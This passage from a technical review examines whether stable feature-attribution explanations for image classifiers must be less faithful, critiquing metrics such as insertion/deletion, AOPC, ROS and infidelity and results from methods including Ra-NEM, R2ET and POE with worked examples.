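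The strongest evidence for this position is the four-feature proof, which involves no measurement error. But the position can't explain why Faithfulness Correlation did not preserve its ranking under invisible noise, because there one score gives inconsistent results while testing the same claim. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such errors exist, but leave open whether the choice of baseline is an error or a difference in meaning. Black and grey patches could be two rough ways of removing the same information, or they could be tests of different claims, one about the effect of black patches and the other about the effect of grey ones.

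A simple check can often show whether scores disagree because of measurement error or because they have different requirements. If two runs of one score disagree, or if the disagreement shrinks with more samples, the cause is measurement error. If two scores still disagree when calculated exactly on a fully known model, they have different requirements. The check does not show whether either requirement is worth having. In Tomsett and colleagues' tests, for example, the edge detector's map of removable pixels was accurate only by luck.

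This also affects the remedy of averaging many scores, because if the scores test different claims, the average depends on how many of each type the evaluator happened to include. Klein and colleagues find that pixel-flipping, insertion and deletion rank methods similarly, so the average in their study gives extra weight to what those three scores test. On point clouds, leaving out the three scores would have made the attention methods look much more faithful.

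Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should decide which claim to test. Their example is the notice in which a US lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the applicant's features. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

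Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The notice faithfully describes how the score difference divides among the factors, but it is a poor guide to the most useful correction. Removing one factor at a time doesn't always solve this problem either. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one has no effect, so neither would appear in the notice.

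A trade-off claim therefore has to specify which kind of faithfulness stability is supposed to reduce. Evidence can settle, for example, whether smoothing makes the map worse at predicting the effect of tiny changes. The broader claim that smoothing makes the map "less faithful" combines several claims, and on point clouds the corresponding scores already conflict.

### Optimising the score directly

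If a score only approximates faithfulness, a method trained to maximise it may exploit its flaws. Ra-NEM, the small network that Møller and colleagues trained for good insertion and deletion scores, provides a test. It reads the internal activations of the network to be explained and produces a map $a$. During training, Møller and colleagues repeatedly choose a random number $k$, keep only the top $k$ pixels of the image $x$, and minimise

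$$\ell = -f_c\big(x_{\mathrm{top}_k(a+g)}\big)$$

where $f_c$ is the explained network's probability for its original class and $g$ is random noise that makes the choice of pixels trainable. Zeros, a blur or noise replace the other pixels. Because $k$ is equally likely to take any value, this maximises an estimate of the area under the insertion curve. The training uses 10,000 ImageNet images and contains no term for stability.

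The table compares Ra-NEM with the best of the eight other methods on each network. Faithfulness is the insertion score minus the deletion score, measured on 1,000 images. Average sensitivity is measured on 100 images, and lower values mean more stable explanations.

| Network | Faithfulness: Ra-NEM | Faithfulness: best other | Sensitivity: Ra-NEM | Sensitivity: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
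| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) | 0.204 | 0.169 (NEMt) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) | 0.168 | 0.079 (IBA) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) | 0.179 | 0.305 (IBA) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.058 | 0.246 (NEMt) |

NEMt is an earlier method of the same type, and IBA adds noise to an image to find the parts a network needs. Averaged over the networks, Ra-NEM ranks first on both measures, with a faithfulness of 0.494 and a sensitivity of 0.152. On VGG16, however, it is the most stable method but ranks fifth for faithfulness. On ResNet50 and ConvNeXt it is the most faithful, but other methods are more stable. Its lead in faithfulness over the runner-up is statistically significant on ConvNeXt but not on ResNet50 or ViT.

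The results are evidence against the idea that optimising for faithfulness must reduce stability, at least when faithfulness is measured as insertion minus deletion. Yeh and colleagues found the opposite when they optimised for infidelity on ImageNet, where the most faithful attribution was also the least stable. The results probably differ because they computed the best attribution separately for each image. Ra-NEM uses one network for all images, which cannot easily fit each image's peculiarities and should produce similar maps for similar images. This restriction may also limit its faithfulness. RISE beats it by 0.137 on VGG16 without training on the score, so Ra-NEM is well short of the best possible score there. Optimising each image separately might increase faithfulness and reduce stability.

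When a method is trained to optimise the score, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Whether it is also evidence of faithfulness depends on what the user wants to know. The score directly measures whether the chosen pixels preserve the prediction when the rest are blanked, so optimising it is legitimate for a user who wants to find such pixels. It is only an indirect measure of what the network relied on in the intact photograph, and Ra-NEM may have learned which fragments trigger a class on a blank background.

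Møller and colleagues offer some evidence that Ra-NEM did not merely learn to exploit the baselines used in the test. They trained versions of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with one replacement value each, then tested them with the usual blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. The version trained only with noise scored 0.465, almost as high as the 0.468 of the version trained with all three replacement values. Ra-NEM could still exploit something all three have in common, such as the network's response to isolated fragments.

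Two further checks are less independent than they appear. In the first, Ra-NEM needs to remove only 17 percent of an image to change the ResNet50's prediction, compared with 24 percent for RISE, but this test again replaces pixels with zeros. In the second, Ra-NEM's maps change almost completely when the explained network's weights are randomised, which Møller and colleagues take as evidence that Ra-NEM does not simply outline objects. But Ra-NEM's small network takes the explained network's activations as input, so scrambling them would disrupt its maps even if it had learned only to outline objects. Damaging Ra-NEM's maps in known ways, or applying it to a model whose workings are fully known, would provide better evidence.

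## Changing the model to get stable explanations

Smoothing stabilises an attribution without changing the model. A developer can instead train the model so that even its raw gradient barely changes when the input changes slightly. The usual method is adversarial training, in which an algorithm finds the small change to each training input that most increases the model's error, and the model learns to classify the altered input correctly. Tan and Tian prove that robust models have robust explanations, but finding out whether those explanations are less faithful means comparing the scores of two different models, and the scores can differ even when both attributions are equally accurate.

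### One ranking on two models

In an invented example, an ordinary model and a robust model use the same four image patches, with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The ordinary model outputs $s$, the total weight of the patches still present. The robust model outputs $1-(1-s)^2$, so its output barely changes when little weight is removed. For both models, the best possible ranking orders the patches by weight.

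| Patches removed, heaviest first | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The robust model's perfect ranking scores worse than the ordinary model's. It scores worse even when the ordinary model's ranking has its two heaviest patches swapped, which makes that ranking wrong and gives it a score of 0.40.

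Insertion gives the opposite result. With the same baseline, the perfect ranking scores 0.70 on the ordinary model and 0.82 on the robust one. On both metrics, the scores of Bansal and colleagues' SmoothGrad maps differed between their ordinary and robust ResNet-50 in the same direction as the perfect ranking's scores, so those differences need not reflect how accurate the maps are.

Robust training can also improve the deletion score. If it makes a model rely on fewer features, the output drops sooner when those features are removed.

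### Normalising by the possible range

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, propose a correction. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the model's output over all removal steps. Comprehensiveness (higher is better) is here the AOPC with the most important features removed first, and sufficiency (lower is better) the AOPC with the least important removed first. For each model and input, Edin and colleagues find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering could reach, and rescale:

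$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

They show the need for this with four small models, each of which reads four features and outputs 1 when all are present.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sum with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
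| Either feature of each pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both features of each pair are needed | 0.65 | 0.925 |

Even the worst ordering on the last model has higher comprehensiveness than the best ordering on the model above it. The model above is the more robust of the two because it can manage with either feature of a pair. Whatever the ordering, its explanations look less faithful by comprehensiveness and more faithful by sufficiency.

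Subtracting one score from the other removes this shift, since the gap between the limits is 0.275 for both paired models. It doesn't remove the effect of relying on fewer features. The gap is 0.25 for the first sum and 0.55 for the second, although the attributions for both are exact.

Edin and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five collections of text. On reviews of up to 12 words, they could try every ordering. The highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect on the first and poor on the second. On longer texts, they approximated the limits with a search that keeps only the most promising orderings. The table gives the Kendall rank correlations between the rankings before and after normalisation.

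| Texts | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changes the ranking of models but mostly preserves the ranking of attribution methods. For a single input and a single model, it cannot change the methods' ranking, because it applies the same increasing function to every score. Their ranking can shift slightly when scores are averaged across texts, because normalisation changes how much each text counts. Comparisons between a raw map and its smoothed version on one network are therefore largely unaffected by whether scores are normalised. Edin and colleagues count eleven earlier studies, including the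 one by Hase and colleagues, that compared AOPC across models without normalising, and they question those studies' conclusions.

Normalisation matches the two ends of the scale across models, but not necessarily the scores in between. In the invented example, the perfect ranking gets 1 on both models, but the ranking with the two heaviest patches swapped gets 0.75 on the ordinary model and 0.80 on the robust one. Normalisation also leaves masked inputs as far from the model's training data as they were before.

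The search also requires many queries, about $BN^2$ for $N$ features, where $B$, the number of orderings it keeps, was 5 for most texts and 1,000 for AG-News. With $B = 5$, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 13 billion queries if each pixel counted as a feature, and about 190,000 if the evaluator divided it into 196 patches. None of the image studies below normalises its scores this way.

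### Infidelity on an adversarially trained network

In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training on MNIST lowers both the max-sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient explanations. They had also found that smoothing explanations lowers both, but adversarial training changes the model while smoothing does not, so the infidelity result here compares explanations of two different models.

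Infidelity is a squared error in the units of the model's output, so it depends on the scale of that output. For the lender's model, the constant attribution of all ones had an infidelity of 4.5. If we halve every weight in the model and every score in the attribution, infidelity falls to 1.125, even though the explanation is exactly as wrong in relative terms. A network trained to react less to perturbations could get a lower infidelity in the same way.

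Dividing by the average squared change in the output would help:

$$\frac{\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)}{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(f(x)-f(x-I))^2\big]}$$

The divisor is the infidelity of an all-zero attribution, so the ratio measures how much of the model's behaviour the attribution fails to predict. The ratio is 0.12 for both versions of the lender's model. Choosing the best multiplier for each attribution, as Yeh and colleagues did in their main experiments, doesn't make the two versions' scores equal, because it rescales the attribution and not the output.

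A developer choosing between the two networks may still care about the lower infidelity if they want explanations with small absolute errors. But a trade-off claim is about different attributions of the same model, so this result neither supports nor refutes it.

### Noise-trained and Bayesian networks

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether robust networks are easier to explain. It trained three networks on CIFAR-10: an ordinary ResNet18 (84 percent accuracy), another ResNet18 on images with added noise (70 percent), and a Bayesian network that carries uncertainty about its weights through every layer (68 percent). It applied six attribution methods to each network. The deletion and insertion tests used 5,000 images, replaced pixels with the mean colour and measured accuracy.

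Deletion and insertion scores rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Their rank correlation, calculated from the published rankings, is −0.83 on the ordinary network, −0.89 on the noise-trained one and −0.71 on the Bayesian one. On the ordinary network, Grad-CAM (applied, unusually, to the first layer) was the only method that did worse than random on deletion and the only one that did better on insertion. Differences between the networks cannot explain this conflict, because each correlation is calculated within a single network.

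These rankings also contain a fair test of smoothing:

| Network | Deletion: gradient, SmoothGrad | Insertion: gradient, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5th, 2nd | 2nd, 3rd |
| Noise-trained | 6th, 3rd | 2nd, 4th |
| Bayesian | 2nd, 4th | 3rd, 4th |

Smoothing makes the gradient less faithful on all three networks when measured by insertion, but more faithful on two of them when measured by deletion. Nielsen and colleagues report ranks but no stability scores, so their table covers only the faithfulness side of the trade-off, though it does compare attributions of the same model.

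To compare networks, they divided each accuracy curve by the curve for a random map. In the invented example, dividing each model's perfect deletion score by its score for a random order gives 0.60 for the ordinary model and 0.68 for the robust one, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Because deletion and insertion disagreed, they proposed a score of their own, also called EvalAttAI. It adds a small multiple of the attribution map $a$ to the image, repeats this for several steps, and counts a steeper fall in accuracy as more faithful:

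$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a$$

No pixel disappears, so the image stays closer to familiar data. But for small steps, the output changes fastest along the gradient, so the score favours the plain gradient by construction. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did score best, and Nielsen and colleagues had said beforehand they considered the plain gradient the most faithful method.

The score is even harder to compare across models than deletion. Adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the gradient to the input changes the output by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f\|^2$. If one model's gradient has length 2 and the other's has length 1, the first model's output moves four times as far, although both gradients are exactly right. A model trained to resist such changes loses less accuracy, so the score rates its explanation as less faithful. Dividing by the accuracy under random noise may correct some of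 this, or may overcorrect if the network was trained on noise.

Using this score, Nielsen and colleagues found no general advantage for robust networks across CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, but they did find the plain gradient more faithful on the Bayesian network than on the other two. The score alone is not enough to establish the second finding, because of its built-in link to robustness.

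### Training for stable top-ranked features

Adversarial training stabilises explanations as a side effect. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, train for it deliberately with a method called R2ET. They argue that people look mainly at the top-ranked features, so a map can change little by the usual distance measures and still mislead, if different features reach the top. R2ET therefore minimises

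$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} - \lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}\big(\Phi_i-\Phi_j\big) + \lambda_2\|H\|$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second rewards large gaps between the gradients of the top $k$ features and those of the rest. The last term keeps the Hessian $H$ small. $H$ describes how fast the gradient changes as the input changes.

In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, the 2024 version of the work, Chen, Guo and colleagues prove why both terms help. No feature can drop out of the top $k$ if the input change is shorter than the smallest gap divided by the largest difference in how fast two gradients change. With a gap of 0.2 and a largest difference of 2, the top features stay in the top $k$ under any change shorter than 0.1.

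The 2022 version measures stability by attacking the explanation. An algorithm alters the input to push features out of the top $k$ without changing the prediction, and the score is the share of the original top $k$ features that remain. R2ET raised this share from 59.0 to 85.7 percent on MNIST and from 66.5 to 75.0 percent on CIFAR-10. On Bank, a table of customer data, it lowered the share from 83.0 to 80.4 percent, while a variant without the Hessian term reached 100 percent.

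Chen and colleagues also report three faithfulness scores: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and the fraction of features one has to remove before the prediction flips. A lower fraction is better. The table gives the results for ADHD, a collection of graphs. The versions marked "selected pairs" compare only the features most likely to swap places. AUC measures how well the network predicts.

| Training | Top 50 kept | Removed before flip (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AUC |
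|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.5% | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| R2ET | 71.6% | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| R2ET, selected pairs | 58.8% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| R2ET without Hessian term | 60.7% | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| The same, selected pairs | 64.2% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Full R2ET improves stability and all three faithfulness scores, but predicts somewhat less well. The two versions without the Hessian term improve stability, flips and comprehensiveness but make sufficiency worse. For these two versions, a trade-off between stability and faithfulness appears only when faithfulness is measured by sufficiency.

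Every row is a different network, and the toy models of Edin and colleagues reproduce both patterns even when the features are ordered perfectly. Changing a toy model so that both features are needed, rather than either one being enough, improves comprehensiveness and worsens sufficiency, as dropping the Hessian term does. Concentrating the weights on one feature instead of spreading them over four improves both scores, as full R2ET does. R2ET's training objective widens the gaps between a few gradients and the rest, so it may well make the network rely on fewer features. The ADHD scores are therefore equally compatible with more faithful explanations and with no change in faithfulness.

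### Two kinds of stability that move apart

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training can make explanations more stable by one measure and less stable by another. On each of three image sets, they trained three versions of a network: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

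Their input-side measure is the structural similarity between the maps of a clean image and a noisy copy with the same predicted class. The ordinary networks were the least stable on every image set, adversarial training helped, and the blurring block helped further. Their output-side measure, relative output stability (ROS), asks whether the map changes more than the output does. It is the largest value, over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class, of

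$$\frac{\big\|(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x'))/\Phi(x)\big\|}{\|z(x)-z(x')\|}$$

where $z$ stands for the class scores and a small constant keeps the divisor above zero. Lower is more stable. For faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, removed the most important pixels first and averaged the fall, so higher is better. Each cell below gives the ordinary, the adversarially trained and the blurred network in turn.

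| Images | Attribution | ROS (lower is more stable) | ROAD (higher is more faithful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Gradient | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |
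| ImageNette | Integrated Gradients | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.38 |

Adversarial training worsens ROS in all six rows. The blurring block recovers part of the loss, but in this table the ordinary network remains the most stable every time. (A later table in the same paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for the blurred CIFAR-10 network, which would put it ahead.)

The robust network's worse ROS is probably due in part to the formula, which divides the change in the map by the change in the output. Suppose a small input change alters an ordinary network's map by 20 percent and its class scores by 0.10, for a ratio of 2. The same input change alters the robust network's map by only 12 percent and its scores by 0.04, for a ratio of 3. The robust network has the worse ROS even though its map changed less, because the change in its scores was smaller by a larger factor.

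The formula also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score, so a move from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a move from 1 to 2. Adversarial training makes maps sparser, so more pixels have scores near zero. The choice between ROS and structural similarity depends on the question. A user who wants the map to change only when the output does has reason to care about ROS, but max-sensitivity measures how much the map changes under small input changes, whether or not the output changes.

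Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the blurring block adds stability without reducing faithfulness. The faithfulness score, ROAD, improves for the gradient on all three image sets. But for Integrated Gradients, ROAD falls on two sets and stays level on the third, while the stability score, ROS, improves on all three, which looks like a small trade-off. The paper gives no margins of error for either score.

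These faithfulness comparisons are also between different models. Bhusal and colleagues used only images that all three networks classify correctly, so every accuracy curve starts from the same point. The networks may still classify those images correctly by different margins. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3 percent with ordinary training to 70.8 percent with adversarial training and 66.6 percent with the blurring block. The two less accurate networks may have smaller margins on the images they classify correctly, in which case they would lose accuracy faster whichever pixels were removed. Measuring each network's accuracy as random pixels were removed would have tested this.

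Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps, and 58 percent found the blurred networks' maps the most comprehensible, compared with 15 percent for the ordinary networks' maps. The students did not know which pixels each network relied on, so their preference is little evidence of faithfulness.

### Stability scores that mix in changed predictions

When a small input change flips the predicted class, the explanation should change too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, point out that common stability scores such as max-sensitivity do not check whether the predicted class has changed. A high max-sensitivity may therefore mean that the explanation is fragile, or only that the model's prediction is.

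Averaging over nearby inputs without separating out those that flip the prediction can make robust training look better at stabilizing explanations than it is. In a hypothetical example, two models' attribution maps both change by 0.2 on average when the prediction stays the same and by 0.9 when it flips. The prediction flips for 20 percent of nearby inputs in the ordinary model and 2 percent in the robust one. The average change is then 0.34 for the ordinary model and 0.21 for the robust one, so the robust model's explanations look much more stable, even though the two models' explanations are equally stable when the prediction doesn't change.

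R2ET's attack and both measures in the study by Bhusal and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the predicted class fixed. The definition of max-sensitivity that Yeh and colleagues used for their adversarially trained network doesn't require a fixed class, though small changes to MNIST digits probably rarely flip the prediction.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared attribution maps only where the top predicted class stayed the same after the image was changed. They applied rotation, a sideways shift, brightening, noise and JPEG compression to about 70,000 images and tested four attribution methods on four networks. In some conditions, predictions changed in up to 99 percent of pairs, in large part because of how the networks were set up. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and not trained further. For the COCO photographs, they were given a new, untrained output layer for 80 classes,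 so their predictions on those photographs were close to arbitrary.

The reported survival rates also conflict. On ImageNet, which was well matched to the networks, the reported average is 63.3 percent, but the ranges reported for each kind of change allow an average of at most 41 percent. The argument for filtering does not depend on these numbers, but the size of the problem on well-matched data remains uncertain.

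On the surviving pairs, Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three data sets. The order of the others depends on the measure. On ImageNet, where higher values mean more stable maps, the results were:

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation, rescaled to 0–1 | Overlap of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 |
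| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 |

LIME is far less stable than Integrated Gradients when measured by structural similarity, but slightly more stable when measured by the overlap of the top 100 entries. A trade-off claim about these two methods could therefore reverse if only the stability measure changed.

Filtering also makes it harder to compare models. A sensitive model keeps its prediction mainly on easy images, far from the boundary between classes, while a robust model keeps it on harder ones too, so their filtered averages are taken over different images. Using only the pairs on which both models keep their predictions would fix this, just as Bhusal and colleagues tested only images that all three networks classified correctly.

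## Trade-offs that follow from definitions

Some trade-off claims rest on proofs, so they hold regardless of the images, baseline or sample size used. But each proof applies only to its own definitions of stability and faithfulness, and to models that meet its conditions.

### Explanations that point to a better decision

A rejected loan applicant may want an explanation that shows what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can always show this and also be continuous, meaning that its output never jumps when the input changes slightly.

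Suppose a user can move the input by at most a distance $\delta$, and is satisfied if the move from $x$ to $y$ brings a utility $u_f(x,y)$ of at least $\tau$. The satisfactory inputs within reach are

$$T(x) = \{\,y : \|x-y\|\le\delta,\ u_f(x,y)\ge\tau\,\}$$

An attribution $\Phi$ is recourse sensitive if, wherever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\Phi(f,x) = \alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some } \alpha>0 \text{ and } y\in T(x)$$

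The attribution only has to point toward a satisfactory input. It may point toward any such input, and its length doesn't matter. If there are none, the attribution may be anything. Although this requirement is deliberately lenient, it can be impossible to meet.

A hypothetical lender illustrates the proof. It approves loans of up to 5,000 and secured loans of 20,000 or more, but nothing in between. Applicants can change the amount they request by at most 8,000.

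| Amount requested | Changes that lead to approval | Attribution must be |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5,000 and below 12,000 | asking for less | negative |
| 12,000 to 13,000 | asking for less or for more | negative or positive |
| Above 13,000 and below 20,000 | asking for more | positive |

A continuous attribution that goes from negative to positive between 12,000 and 13,000 must equal zero somewhere in that range. An applicant at that point is told that the amount makes no difference, although asking for either less or more would work.

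The general proof constructs a similar model for any reach $\delta$, with one output in the middle and another on both sides. It assumes that the user's utility depends only on the model's outputs, and that some change of output would satisfy a user who is not yet satisfied.

The conflict arises only if some users can succeed by moving in either direction. If applicants could change the amount by at most 7,000, nobody between 12,000 and 13,000 could get approval, so the attribution could pass through zero in that range without misleading anyone.

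The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one failure. In the example, "amount minus 12,500" is continuous and points the right way for every rejected applicant except the one who asks for exactly 12,500. The theorem also sets no lower limit on max-sensitivity unless the scale is fixed, for example by giving every arrow length 1. An attribution of −1 below 12,500 and +1 from there on is recourse sensitive and jumps by 2. Because arrows can otherwise have any length, the values could instead be −0.001 and +0.001, which would reduce the jump to 0.002.

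Fokkema and colleagues also show that familiar methods can fail. In one test, a model accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in brightness between person and background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero everywhere, and so is SmoothGrad's map. The user sees a blank explanation, even though lightening or darkening the background could get the picture accepted.

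Another example, for Integrated Gradients, depends more on how the user reads the attribution. The model is $e^{-x^2}$, the baseline is 0 and the user wants a lower output. At $x=2$ the attribution is −0.98, which correctly measures how much lower the output is at 2 than at 0. A user who reads the negative sign as the direction to move would decrease $x$, which raises the output.

### Ways round the recourse theorem

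Models avoid the conflict if their set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the arrow to the nearest accepted input is then both continuous and recourse sensitive. A linear scorecard with a cut-off meets this condition, but the lender with two separate approval zones does not.

They also consider ignoring the inputs that have more than one nearest accepted input. The set of these inputs has zero volume, so a random user almost never sits exactly on one. But every user close to one has near neighbours who get a very different explanation, and in extreme cases all users could be that close. They would give up continuity when the two properties conflict, because such an explanation is meant to help the user change the decision.

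A third option is to explain the decision in terms of new features in which the model is linear. A fourth is to return a set of attributions that lists many or all of the directions that work. In the loan example, the applicant at 12,500 would then learn that both directions lead to approval.

Sets remove only part of the discontinuity. "Ask for more" joins the set at 12,000, and "ask for less" drops out just above 13,000. Each change is still a jump under the Hausdorff distance, one of the measures that Fokkema and colleagues suggest for comparing sets. But sufficiently close inputs always share at least one option, whereas a single arrow has to flip from one direction to the other.

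### Staying close to the gradient

Tadesse and colleagues define both properties as losses, so they can measure degrees of conflict. Their method, POE (Property Optimized Explanations), chooses the attribution that minimises a weighted sum:

$$\lambda_F\int\|\Phi(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2dx \;+\; \lambda_R\iint\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2\,s(x,x')\,dx\,dx'$$

The first term measures gradient matching and is zero only if the attribution is the raw gradient. The second term penalises differences between the attributions of two inputs, weighted by the inputs' similarity $s$, and is zero only if the attribution is the same for all similar inputs. Both terms can be zero only if the gradient is constant, that is, if the model is linear.

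Although the conflict is certain for every other model, it can be mild. Take two similar inputs where a one-feature model has gradients of 1 and 3, and let the two weights add up to 1. The best attributions are:

| Weight on stability | Attributions | Faithfulness loss | Stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 and 2.67 | 0.22 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 and 2.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
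| close to 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first step more than halves the stability loss and adds about a ninth of the faithfulness loss that full stability would add. Small departures from the raw gradient barely raise the faithfulness loss because it is at its minimum there.

Minimising the sum over all possible inputs looks intractable because the best attribution at one input depends on those at its neighbours. Tadesse and colleagues solve this problem with Gaussian process regression, a standard way to estimate an unknown function from noisy measurements. The method starts with a prior assumption about how fast the function varies and finds the most probable function given the data. Here the unknown function is the explanation, the measurements are the model's gradients, and the prior assumption serves as the stability term. Tadesse and colleagues prove that the most probable function approaches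 the minimiser as the number of measured gradients grows.

This link slightly changes the meaning of stability. The similarity weights come from inverting the Gaussian process's kernel, the formula for how closely values at two inputs should agree. With the Gaussian kernel they use for images, some weights are negative. For example, among three equally spaced inputs on a line, the weight between the outer two is always negative. So the stability term is better understood as a penalty on rapid variation than as an average of differences.

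They compared POE with SmoothGrad on simple functions whose inputs ran from −5 to 5, giving every pair of inputs equal weight in the stability loss. They found that SmoothGrad's noise level often failed to exchange one property for the other. The algebra for a noise level of 1 explains why:

| Model, per feature | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Stability loss | Faithfulness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
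| $x^3$ | $3x^2$ | $3x^2+3$ | unchanged | worse |
| $e^x$ | $e^x$ | $1.65\,e^x$ | worse | worse |
| $\sin x$ | $\cos x$ | $0.61\cos x$ | better | worse |

Smoothing adds a constant to the cubic model's gradient, so the differences between gradients at different inputs stay the same. It enlarges the exponential model's gradient, so both losses rise. Only the sine model shows the expected trade-off. The rule that Gaussian averaging shrinks every wave in the gradient doesn't apply to the first two models, because their gradients grow without limit.

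For the exponential and sine models, smoothing multiplies the whole attribution by one number. If an evaluator first scaled all attributions to the same length, as Yeh and colleagues did before measuring max-sensitivity, smoothing would not change stability or faithfulness for either model.

On ten ImageNet photographs, Tadesse and colleagues found that the existing methods clustered in one region, away from the best achievable combinations of stability and faithfulness. POE reached those combinations, which is expected because they scored it on the losses it minimises. Under these definitions, someone using an existing method can often improve stability without losing faithfulness, even though there is a strict trade-off among the best attributions.

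### Smoothness measured by frequency

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat an attribution map as a sum of spatial waves. Grainy maps contain many short waves, which have high frequencies. Their measure of complexity is the expected frequency,

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$. A lower value means a smoother map.

Faithfulness is measured by the explanation gap, which is the squared difference, summed over the data, between the gradient of the model $f$ and the gradient of $\tilde f$, the smoother function that a method in effect explains. The plain gradient explains $f$ itself, so its gap is zero by definition. Smoothing removes high frequencies, and the gap grows as more of them are removed.

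Most methods have no explicit stand-in, so the gap is hard to compute directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead use the absolute difference in expected frequency between the method's map and the plain gradient. The table lists the expected frequency first and this difference second, on a common scale.

| Method | ReLU network | Network with smoothed ReLUs | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390, 0 | 0.202, 0 | 0.263, 0 |
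| SmoothGrad | 0.286, 0.104 | 0.196, 0.005 | 0.247, 0.017 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293, 0.097 | 0.177, 0.025 | 0.133, 0.130 |

In each column, the two numbers add up to the gradient's expected frequency, apart from rounding. This must be true for any map smoother than the gradient, because the substitute gap is the amount by which the expected frequency fell. The table therefore contains one measurement in two forms and would show a one-for-one trade-off whatever the maps looked like.

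The substitute can also miss serious errors. Shifting a heat map sideways, so that pixels leaving one edge return at the other, doesn't change its frequencies. The shifted map would therefore have a gap of zero while highlighting the wrong part of the image. This insensitivity to shifts is a defect in a measure of faithfulness, although Mehrpanah and colleagues list it as an advantage. The original gap doesn't have this problem because it compares the gradients point by point.

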